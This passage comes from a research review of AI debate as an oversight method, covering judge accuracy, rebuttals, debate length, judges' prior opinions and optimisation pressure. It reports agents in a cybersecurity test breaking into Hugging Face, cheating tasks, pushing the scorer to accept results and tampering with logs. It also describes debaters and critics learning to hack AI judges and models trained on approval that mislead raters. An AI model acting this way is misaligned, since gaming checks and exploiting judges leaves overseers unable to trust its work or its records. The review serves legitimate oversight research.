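| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
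| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Removing the rebuttals changed the score by less than 0.02 in seven rows. In the remaining row, the weakest judge scored 0.05 higher without them. One-sided speeches did more harm. In mathematics, all three judges scored 0.07 to 0.11 lower when the consultant went on to defend its solution. The transcripts show the consultant persuading judges to accept wrong answers.

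The result on rebuttals may not apply to other kinds of debate. The critic has already seen the solution when it writes its opening, so the shortened debate still contains a claim and a reply, whereas Parrish and colleagues' one-turn debates had no reply. The critic can also agree with the solution, which leaves the two sides little to argue about. One commenter on the post thought the setup resembled a grader with extra help more than adversarial debate. When debaters have to defend opposing answers, the first reply may itself be false, and the honest side then needs another turn to rebut it.

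The judges may also have followed the critic without really weighing the argument. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect a good deal of rubber-stamping. More speeches, whatever they contain, would do little to help a judge that bases its verdict on the critic's position.

Sometimes the judge seems to have relied on the critic's message instead of checking the solution itself. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict on code, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates. The critic hardly changed its scores, however. A person reading a long transcript might also summarize what each side said instead of checking it, although these experiments cannot show how often that would happen.

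Elasky and Nakasako had earlier got worse results when each debater could choose its own position. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and AI judges did as well or better when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

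A third turn was more useful in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI judge's verdicts supplied the reward for training. In its debates, Alice gives an answer, Bob responds, and in the longest version Alice replies. With that reply, a deliberately weakened judge was nearly as accurate on the validation questions as the normal judge was without it. The inequality at the start of this section would predict something similar, since a weak judge has more errors to correct. But in training with the weakened judge, Alice also used her extra turn to put pressure on the judge, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

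### From a thousand words to seventy thousand messages

The exchanges in all the human experiments are short compared with what AI agents now write. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment limited debates to 600. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board over seven days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

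If these averaged 100 words each, they would total 7 million words. At 150 words a minute, roughly the pace of the story experiments on memory, one person would need about 780 hours to read them. Reading one of Michael and colleagues' sessions at that pace would take seven minutes.

The investigation was much shorter than 780 hours. According to beSpacific's repost of METR's report (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Even if all three had spent eight hours a day on nothing but the messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They must have left most of the material unread or relied on searches and summaries.

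The investigators found that the agents worked out how to cheat on any task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, which is a problem for anyone who judges AI systems from their records. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, although they said it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

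These agents were cooperating, so their messages were not a debate, but a debate about them could be quite short. One side might argue that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and the other that they were testing how it worked, with each quoting a dozen messages. The judge would have a manageable transcript but see almost none of the evidence. Quoting 3.5% of the material, the average share in Michael and colleagues' human debates, would take 245,000 words, or about 27 hours of reading. A 1,000-word debate made up entirely of quotations would show the judge about 0.014% of the material, and the verdict would depend heavily on whether the honest debater had found the right messages.

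### How to test length on its own

To find out how a debate's length affects the judge, researchers would have to assign the length at random, because judges who choose it themselves ask for more rounds when the question is hard. Debaters would also need to know the limit beforehand. A debater with ten rounds may save a quotation it would use immediately if it had only two, so cutting a long debate short doesn't fairly show how a short one would have gone.

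Researchers would also have to control what the additional words contain. They could prepare three versions of each debate: one of 1,000 words, one of 10,000 words that repeats and elaborates the same evidence, and one of 10,000 words that adds new evidence. A fall in accuracy from the short version to the repetitive one would measure the burden of reading more, and the difference between the two long versions would measure the value of the new evidence. Other versions could divide the same number of words into three rounds or thirty, or move the decisive quotation from the opening to the middle. Researchers would also need to separately vary reading time and whether judges can consult the transcript when they give their verdict. A judge who has ten minutes to read 10,000 words is mostly being tested on skimming.

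The experiment would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 79%, researchers would need about 940 verdicts on each version, nearly as many as Khan and colleagues collected in their whole final test. Reading 10,000 words at 150 words a minute takes over an hour, so collecting 940 verdicts on a version that long would take more than 1,000 hours. Researchers would need even more verdicts because those from the same judge or on the same question are not fully independent. About 260 verdicts per version would be enough to detect a fall of ten points, so it would make sense to look for large effects first.

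Some judges could report a probability after every round. Researchers could then estimate c and s directly by counting how often judges switch from a wrong verdict to a right one after another round, and how often they switch from right to wrong. Other judges should report only at the end, in case stating a view early makes people cling to it. Michael and colleagues' data already contain probabilities for each round, but only for rounds that the judge asked for.

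## Judges who begin with an opinion

Most people already have opinions about vaccines or climate change, though not about the ending of a story they have never read. Many also have a view on how far to trust an AI system. Three recent experiments measured how such opinions affect verdicts. In two, judges heard AI systems argue both sides, and the judges' answers improved. In the third, people checked the answers of one model that they knew was usually right. After about 20 minutes of research, they had become more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

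### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to say whether claims about the disease were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

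A judge's general outlook did not help much in judging a particular claim. Someone who believes that masks work might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

In each session, the judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again. The judge could ask questions, and the models could cite sources the researchers had given them. The 448 debates and 448 consultancies lasted about 11 minutes on average.

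Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in both groups. In consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, and about 5 points higher for sceptics. The gap for sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2), as could the difference between the two groups' gaps (p = 0.13), so it is not clear that debate helps mainstream judges more.

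The conference version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. Since the overall advantage on COVID-19 was about 10 points, the advantage on climate was presumably closer to 4.

Accuracy fell most when a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's initial answer, dropping from 65.5% to 52.6% across 116 sessions. Two-thirds of these judges switched to the consultant's answer, although Rahman and colleagues, who report these figures, suggest that disagreement often made judges resist. The consultant was right in 40 of the sessions, and 31 judges switched to the right answer. In the other 76, the judge was right at first, and 46 switched to the wrong answer.

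These judges would have been more accurate if they had given in less often. They were right about two times in three at the start, so a consultant who disagreed with them was wrong about two times in three. Tossing a coin to decide whether to give in would have made them right half the time, not much worse than 52.6%.

Given the research on biased assimilation, one would also expect more resistance. Sceptics gave in to honest consultants 31 times out of 43, almost as often as mainstream judges did, but they gave in to dishonest ones much less often (25 out of 64). General distrust of AI systems doesn't explain the difference, because it would have made sceptics resist both.

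### What a second debater changes

Carro and colleagues studied weaker opinions. Before their debates on little-known technologies, they asked each participant to choose between two general statements, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. Participants then chose between two narrower statements, rated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

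One debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded exploratory research. One debater cited the ban and the Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judges were not allowed to look anything up, so they had to decide which debater was more believable.

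As in the previous section, c is the share of wrong verdicts that further argument corrects, and s is the share of right verdicts that it makes wrong. Judges in both studies gave a verdict before and after the exchange, so c and s can be calculated from the results.

| Judges and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
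| COVID-19, mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42% | 36% |
| COVID-19, sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| COVID-19, sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. It did better overall because far fewer judges abandoned a right answer.

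The COVID-19 results show how this happened. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when an honest consultant contradicted them, but only 45% of the time in debate, where a second debater defended their mistake. Judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when a dishonest consultant contradicted them, compared with 15% in debate. The second debater made both honest and dishonest arguments less persuasive, but weakened the dishonest ones more.

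Consultancy also made judges overconfident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, even though accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a judge states and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have done better by always saying 50%.

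Debate was less effective with people who were confident and wrong. Among COVID-19 judges who started wrong with at least 70% confidence, a third corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after consultancy, though the difference could be due to chance.

### How much judges gained from debate

The 92 judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment may have ended up no better than guessing. Guessing alone would produce a result at least as far from an even split about 17% of the time. But the judges' improvement over the starting point was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

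The starting point was unusually low, as judges in the study's other groups began between 50% and 52%. Much of the difference came from people who held the false general belief. They were right on only 20% of the specific questions at first, compared with 30% to 38% for people with the same belief in the other groups.

A low start makes improvement easier, because random switching will correct more answers than it spoils. Of the 92 judges, 54 started out wrong, and 23 changed their answers. Random switching would have produced about 13 or 14 changes from wrong to right and 9 or 10 the other way, for a net gain of about four points. Instead, 19 judges switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Random switching would produce 19 or more changes to the right answer less than 2% of the time. The low start can explain about four of the 16 points, and the rest is probably due to the debate.

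Another 232 people judged debates alone before joining panels. Accuracy across all 324 judges, including the original 92, rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a margin of error of about five points on the final figure. That is clearly better than guessing, but about four judges in ten still chose the wrong answer. The combined results suggest that the gain from debate was closer to ten points than to 16.

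The comparison with consultancy is less certain because only 80 people took part in it. Even the gap between 58.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance.

Accuracy rose the most among people with the false general belief, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still gave the wrong answer after the debate. Among people with the true general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%.

### Whether a correction carries over to related questions

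If a debate corrects someone's mistaken belief, they should also do better on other questions that depend on it. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Learning from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should have made this question easier.

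Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. The second figure is close to the 57.6% for judges who answered the question under debate, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a large loss of accuracy on the new questions cannot be ruled out.

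The new question may also have been easier or harder than the original. A better test would give some people the new question without a debate and compare their answers with those of people who had read one.

All of the improvement came from people with the false general belief, who went from 31% to 48%, while the others fell from 73% to 71%. One would expect this if the debate had taught the first group a general fact, such as that the Concorde carried passengers. The researchers had told the debaters to tie every argument to the general statement on their side, so a judge was likely to come across such a fact. Without this instruction, debaters might argue only about the specific question, and the judge would then learn less that was useful for other questions.

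### Checking a model that is usually right

Judges in these experiments had no reason to assume that a particular AI speaker was right, though people often have such a reason in ordinary use. Rahman and colleagues' judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would be as accurate as judges of a debate. With a consultant that was right more often, they would be more accurate than debate judges but would still accept most of its mistakes.

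In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues studied judges who began with an opinion. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and experts wrote or checked the material.

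For every question, participants did the following:

1. They stated a probability for each answer.
2. They read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that it was correct most of the time but not always. Half the participants also read six suggestions from the same model about what to look up.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and then gave their final probabilities.

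GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants with the research suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. Someone who always agreed with the model would have done slightly better than either group.

On average, participants moved towards GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, but they moved less when it was wrong, so they learned something from their research. When they found nothing that contradicted the answer, they often took this as a sign that it was correct. One participant who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

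A person can rationally become more confident after a search that finds nothing. Suppose that a search finds a contradiction 40% of the time when the model is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. A person who finds no contradiction should multiply the odds that the model is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises confidence of 75% to about 82%. Some people will therefore reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer.

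But this shouldn't happen on average. When the model is wrong, 40% of searches will find a contradiction, and each of those should divide the odds by four. Using natural logarithms, the average change in log odds for wrong answers should be

0.6 × log(1.5) + 0.4 × log(0.25) ≈ −0.31.

The average is still negative with other figures, as long as the search is informative and the person knows how informative it is. Recchia and colleagues' participants moved in the opposite direction on average. They may have overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake, or taken ambiguous material as support for the model.

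Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which is a reasonable interpretation but not the only one. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trusting the model from the effect of a misleading question. A layperson who never saw the answer might find the same unhelpful web pages and reach the same wrong conclusion. There were also only 12 questions on which the model was wrong.

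The research suggestions did not help, and may have done slight harm. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that an average of 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to only 55% among those it had marked as high priority. GPT-4 had made these mistakes itself, so it may have been unable to direct people to them.

Improving on a model also gets harder as the model gets better. People do better than the model when (1 − a) × c > a × s, the inequality from the previous section, where a is here the model's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that people reject, and s is the share of its right answers that they reject. This means c has to be more than three times s for a model that is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times s for one that is right 95% of the time. A person who rejects 5% of the better model's right answers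 would have to catch 95% of its mistakes just to match it.

A person who always agrees with a model will match its accuracy but catch none of its mistakes, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. It would be more useful to count the mistakes people catch and the correct answers they reject.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different baselines. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. compared debate with what people believed beforehand, or with a consultant that was wrong half the time. Recchia et al. compared people with the model itself, but their participants also improved a great deal on their own starting point. Before seeing GPT-4's answer, they assigned the right answer a probability close to 50% on average, and they ended up choosing it almost three-quarters of the time.

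It is unclear how well the debate experiments would do by the stricter standard. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5, the debating model, would have answered their questions correctly alone. If it would have been right 90% of the time, people would have done much better by asking it directly than by judging a debate between two copies of it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people using an oversight protocol had done better than people who consulted a leading model that gave its own answer.

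Having an opponent probably matters too. Participants who checked GPT-4's answers had to find its mistakes themselves, in subjects they knew little about. An opponent could have told them which legal exception didn't apply or which word the model had mistranslated. But an opponent who cannot reply may not be enough, since people who read the one-turn debates in Recchia and colleagues' smaller experiment did no better than the model alone.

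The experiments also differed in the kind of opinion people held. Someone who thinks that COVID-19 vaccines are dangerous has a belief about the subject, which a debater can challenge with evidence. Participants in the GPT-4 experiment had few opinions about Lojban, but they believed that the model was usually right. An argument about Lojban grammar doesn't disprove that belief. The belief was also correct, so the hard part was recognising when the model was wrong.

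A debate judge could have the same difficulty. Each debater has to defend the side it is given, but the judge may know or guess which answer the model would give if asked directly. If they trust the model, they may favour that answer before the debate starts. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether oversight protocols still work in this situation. Researchers could tell some judges which answer the model prefers and how often the model is right, tell others nothing, and compare how often each group catches the model's mistakes.

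### Verdicts without tests of recall

All three experiments measured verdicts and confidence, but not how much judges remembered. Carro and colleagues included an attention check on an uncontroversial part of the discussion, but used it to exclude people. Across all their experiments, they recruited about 690 participants and kept 507 responses after exclusions. Their accuracy figures therefore describe judges who read with some care, and less attentive judges might do worse.

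As with the missed arguments in the story experiments, these results don't show whether judges who kept a wrong answer had forgotten the honest debater's evidence or found it unconvincing.

Rahman and colleagues asked judges to explain each final answer in writing, and Recchia and colleagues collected similar explanations. Researchers could compare explanations of the COVID-19 debates with the transcripts to check which arguments judges mentioned, whether they attributed them to the right side, and whether they mentioned more of those that agreed with their original opinion. This would be a weaker measure of memory than a direct test, because people leave out much of what they remember when they explain a decision.

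## What happens when arguments are optimised to persuade the judge

Most debaters that people have judged so far wrote each argument once, but in Khan and colleagues' final test, a second model chose each speech from 16 drafts. An AI system trained on judges' verdicts makes many thousands of attempts, and each win makes it more likely to argue the same way again. If a rare type of misleading argument works on the judge, training can make it common. Experiments measure a judge's average accuracy on the arguments that debaters happened to write, so the judge may do much worse against the arguments that training produces.

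Suppose that 2% of the arguments a debater could write for a false answer would persuade the judge, and that the debater can tell which ones. The chance that at least one of n independent drafts works is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

Suppose a judge accepts 2% of false arguments, and a debater who can predict the verdicts writes several drafts and submits one that the judge will accept, if there is one. If the drafts' chances are independent, the debater succeeds 2% of the time with one draft, 28% with 16 and 87% with 100, although the judge is equally competent each time. Real debaters can't predict verdicts perfectly, and this example has no opponent, so the real increase should be smaller. But an experimenter who tried one draft per question would conclude that the judge rejects 98% of false arguments, which is far too optimistic for a debater with 100 drafts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in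 AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes a stricter way to measure a debate design, by how accurate the most persuasive answer is.

Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests diverse juries as a possible remedy. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge has to be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims an adversary could steer the debate towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments tested only the average case, because their debaters argued for statements the researchers had written in advance.

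### How far presentation moves human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rhetoric can change people's verdicts. In debates about detective stories with known culprits, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, in six speeches altogether. A model then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known bias, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

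Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, the rewritten side would therefore win about 59% of the time. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own.

The rewriting favoured the side accusing the culprit as often as the other side, so its effects would largely cancel out in the average accuracy across all the debates. A researcher who looked only at that average could miss how easily rhetoric had changed individual verdicts.

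Liu and colleagues also selected the rewritten debates. They kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, and otherwise tried again. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on arguments already selected for persuasiveness, which is a mild form of optimisation. Although the selection used AI judges, the arguments also worked on people. The study had no comparison group of unselected rewrites, so we can't tell how much the selection added.

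### Ambiguous language

People can find ways to exploit a debate's rules without machine learning. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a project in which human debaters argued before human judges, often about physics. Whenever the dishonest side found a way to win unfairly, the researchers changed the rules.

Ambiguity was one of the main problems. A dishonest debater could make a vague statement early on and, when the honest debater refuted one meaning, claim to have intended another. To notice the switch, a judge would have to compare the later explanation with the original wording, and people forget wording quickly. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination, which makes it hard for a debater to change a statement's meaning later.

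A debater could also make several claims that were each correct but together gave a false impression. An honest opponent who had to pick one claim to dispute would then have nothing false to attack. Asking judges whether a claim was true was another problem, since people disagree about whether some sentences are true at all. The researchers therefore asked judges which of two answers was better instead.

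### A flaw that nobody can find

The project did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

For example, an accountant looks at a small shop's books and is sure that the shop can't have earned as much as the books show, because she has seen hundreds of similar shops. The books have 128 entries, and one of them is false. The debater defending the books did not compile them and doesn't know which entry is false either. The judge is a layperson who can't assess the accountant's experience and has time to investigate only one entry.

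If the accountant knew where the false entry was, she could lead the debate to it in seven choices. She would say whether it was in the first 64 entries or the last 64, then choose between two groups of 32, and so on. If she doesn't know, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly seven times in a row is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. The judge will therefore almost certainly find that the entry they arrive at is genuine. The accountant would have predicted this, since she thinks any particular entry is more than 99% likely to be genuine.

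Checking more entries doesn't help much. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the books are equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false entry. If 16 randomly chosen entries turn out to be genuine, the chance that the books are sound rises only from 50% to 53%. After 64 genuine entries, it is still only 67%.

The judge can't reject every argument of this type, because some honest arguments are equally long. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the accountant does. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side says is probably sound and the other says probably isn't, and a series of checks that find nothing wrong.

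Barnes and Christiano also give a mathematical example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, although tests prove that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which for any X could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it, so failing to find a mistake in one argument is stronger evidence that it is sound than failing to find one in the other.

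Barnes and Christiano found the physics debates harder to fix. Their partly expanded examples of honest arguments already contained about 30 sub-questions, with less than half the argument laid out. The two sides' answers to the last sub-questions were also very close, with the widest gap being about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. When judges in Michael and colleagues' study felt nearly sure, they were overconfident by more than the gap between the two sides' answers here.

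Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw. Real debaters often know things through experience, as the accountant does, and that experience may not tell them which step of someone else's argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more claims than they can support with an argument a layperson could check step by step. They are less sure how much obfuscated arguments matter in ordinary free-form debate, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to confuse the judge. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to deal with obfuscated arguments.

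### What training on approval teaches

Human raters can reward a persuasive mistake even when nobody is debating. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes. A rise in raters' approval is therefore hard to interpret without counting how many of the approved answers are wrong.

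Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who wrote that 2026 paper, replaced the human raters with an AI judge. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model for being correct.

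When the model worked without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy first improved and then fell. The model wrote some of its solutions to influence the judge rather than to solve the problem. One tactic for doing this appeared in about 90% of solutions within the first third of training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

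Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, trained from the same model, which won whenever the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy now held up over a long period of training, and so did the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for the run that used the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

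(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The improvement of two percentage points is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The researchers also warn that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and so overstate the certainty of the higher peak.

This result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters.

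Telling the critic to be honest made no difference. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to attack them because it received more reward for doing so.

### When the critic hacks the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained two debaters, a proposer and a critic, on mathematics before an AI judge weaker than they were. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, and with the weaker of the two judges tested, it did better than a model trained without a critic. But after about 50 training steps of the four-turn version, that judge's verdicts became much less accurate. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, right or wrong, so the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The same problem developed more slowly with the stronger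 judge.

Solutions could improve while verdicts got worse because the proposer was still rewarded for being right. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. It wrongly rejects 70% of the correct solutions, but the proposer is still three times as likely to win with a correct solution as with an incorrect one. Wells and colleagues point out that this might be acceptable if the developer wants only the solutions. It would not be acceptable if someone used the verdicts to decide which solutions to trust.

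The researchers blame the rules for much of the failure. The critic gained nothing by admitting that a solution was correct, and it always spoke last. They also urge caution about the improvement in solutions, because the published curves come from a single random seed, they put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison without a critic, and they did not run all the controls they wanted.

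The two studies emphasise opposite results, but their findings agree more than their titles suggest. Kenton and colleagues also saw their critic dominate until they limited how much it could write. They attribute some of the remaining difference between the studies to the tasks. Wells and colleagues restricted how long their model could reason, perhaps because it could already solve most of its problems.

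Kenton and colleagues also found evidence that exploiting a judge is easier to learn than mathematics. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. Their explanation is that a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every question, while different problems need different mathematics. If people's weaknesses are as consistent, a debater could learn them on easy questions and exploit them on hard ones.

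Neither study used human judges, and people might not fail in the same way. A person can notice repeated tricks and adapt, as Michael and colleagues' judges did when they learned which questions exposed GPT-4. But a judge who sees only a few of a system's debates has less chance to notice them.

### AI systems compared with expert debaters

Experiments with human debaters could underestimate how persuasive an AI debater might be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could earn a bonus for each conversation.

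The debaters, who had trained for years, moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI moved them by about 13 points, which is 4.6 points more than the debaters (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1) and more than one and a half times their effect.

However, the study measured changes in opinion about policy, not whether people reached a correct answer. The conversations also resemble consultancy more than debate, because each participant heard from only one persuader. The results suggest that a person facing a single AI adviser could be easier to influence than earlier experiments with human consultants implied. In a debate, an AI system with the same ability to persuade would argue the other side.

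### When an equally trained opponent is enough

If both debaters become more persuasive, the effects might cancel. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were 84% accurate, or right at odds of about 5.25 to 1. Liu and colleagues' rewriting multiplied the odds for one side by about 1.4 in an even debate. If only the dishonest debater had this advantage, the judge's odds of being right would fall to about 3.7 to 1, or 79% accuracy, but if both debaters had it, accuracy would stay at 84%.

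When Khan and colleagues optimised both debaters to be more persuasive, judges became more accurate, so the honest side must have gained more than the dishonest one. A likely reason is that both could quote the story. Greater skill helps the honest debater find a more convincing passage, but the story still contains no passage that proves the false answer. People's accuracy had little room to improve, though, because it was already high in the first experiment, where arguments weren't selected from multiple drafts.

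An opponent is enough only if it can find the flaw. Training the accountant to argue more forcefully would not help her find the false entry, and it might teach her opponent to sound more confident. Arnesen, Rein and Michael state a related condition in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They expect better debaters to produce better verdicts as long as models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. Their trained debaters did improve the judge's accuracy. An earlier attempt at debate training, described in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), had not improved it significantly.

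A critic that finds a flaw may still fail to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. In ordinary debate training, the critic never had to lead the judge to the correct verdict, because it could win by attacking every solution.

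For debate to work, the judge has to treat a rebuttal as a reason to check the argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic's opening led some AI judges to do this. The share of their mistakes that involved relying on shortcuts was 26 percentage points lower than in consultancy. Another judge, gpt-oss, reached the same verdict with and without a critic in 92% of cases, apparently because it treated the critic as another source to defer to. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. A judge below it wouldn't be able to tell a misleading argument from an accurate rebuttal, even if both debaters were trained harder.

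The rules also have to give the honest side a chance to answer. Wells and colleagues' critic could save an unfair attack for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) optimised debaters by generating many drafts and keeping the ones that did best with an AI judge. They found that where debaters had begun to exploit the judge, more rounds of debate reduced the exploitation.

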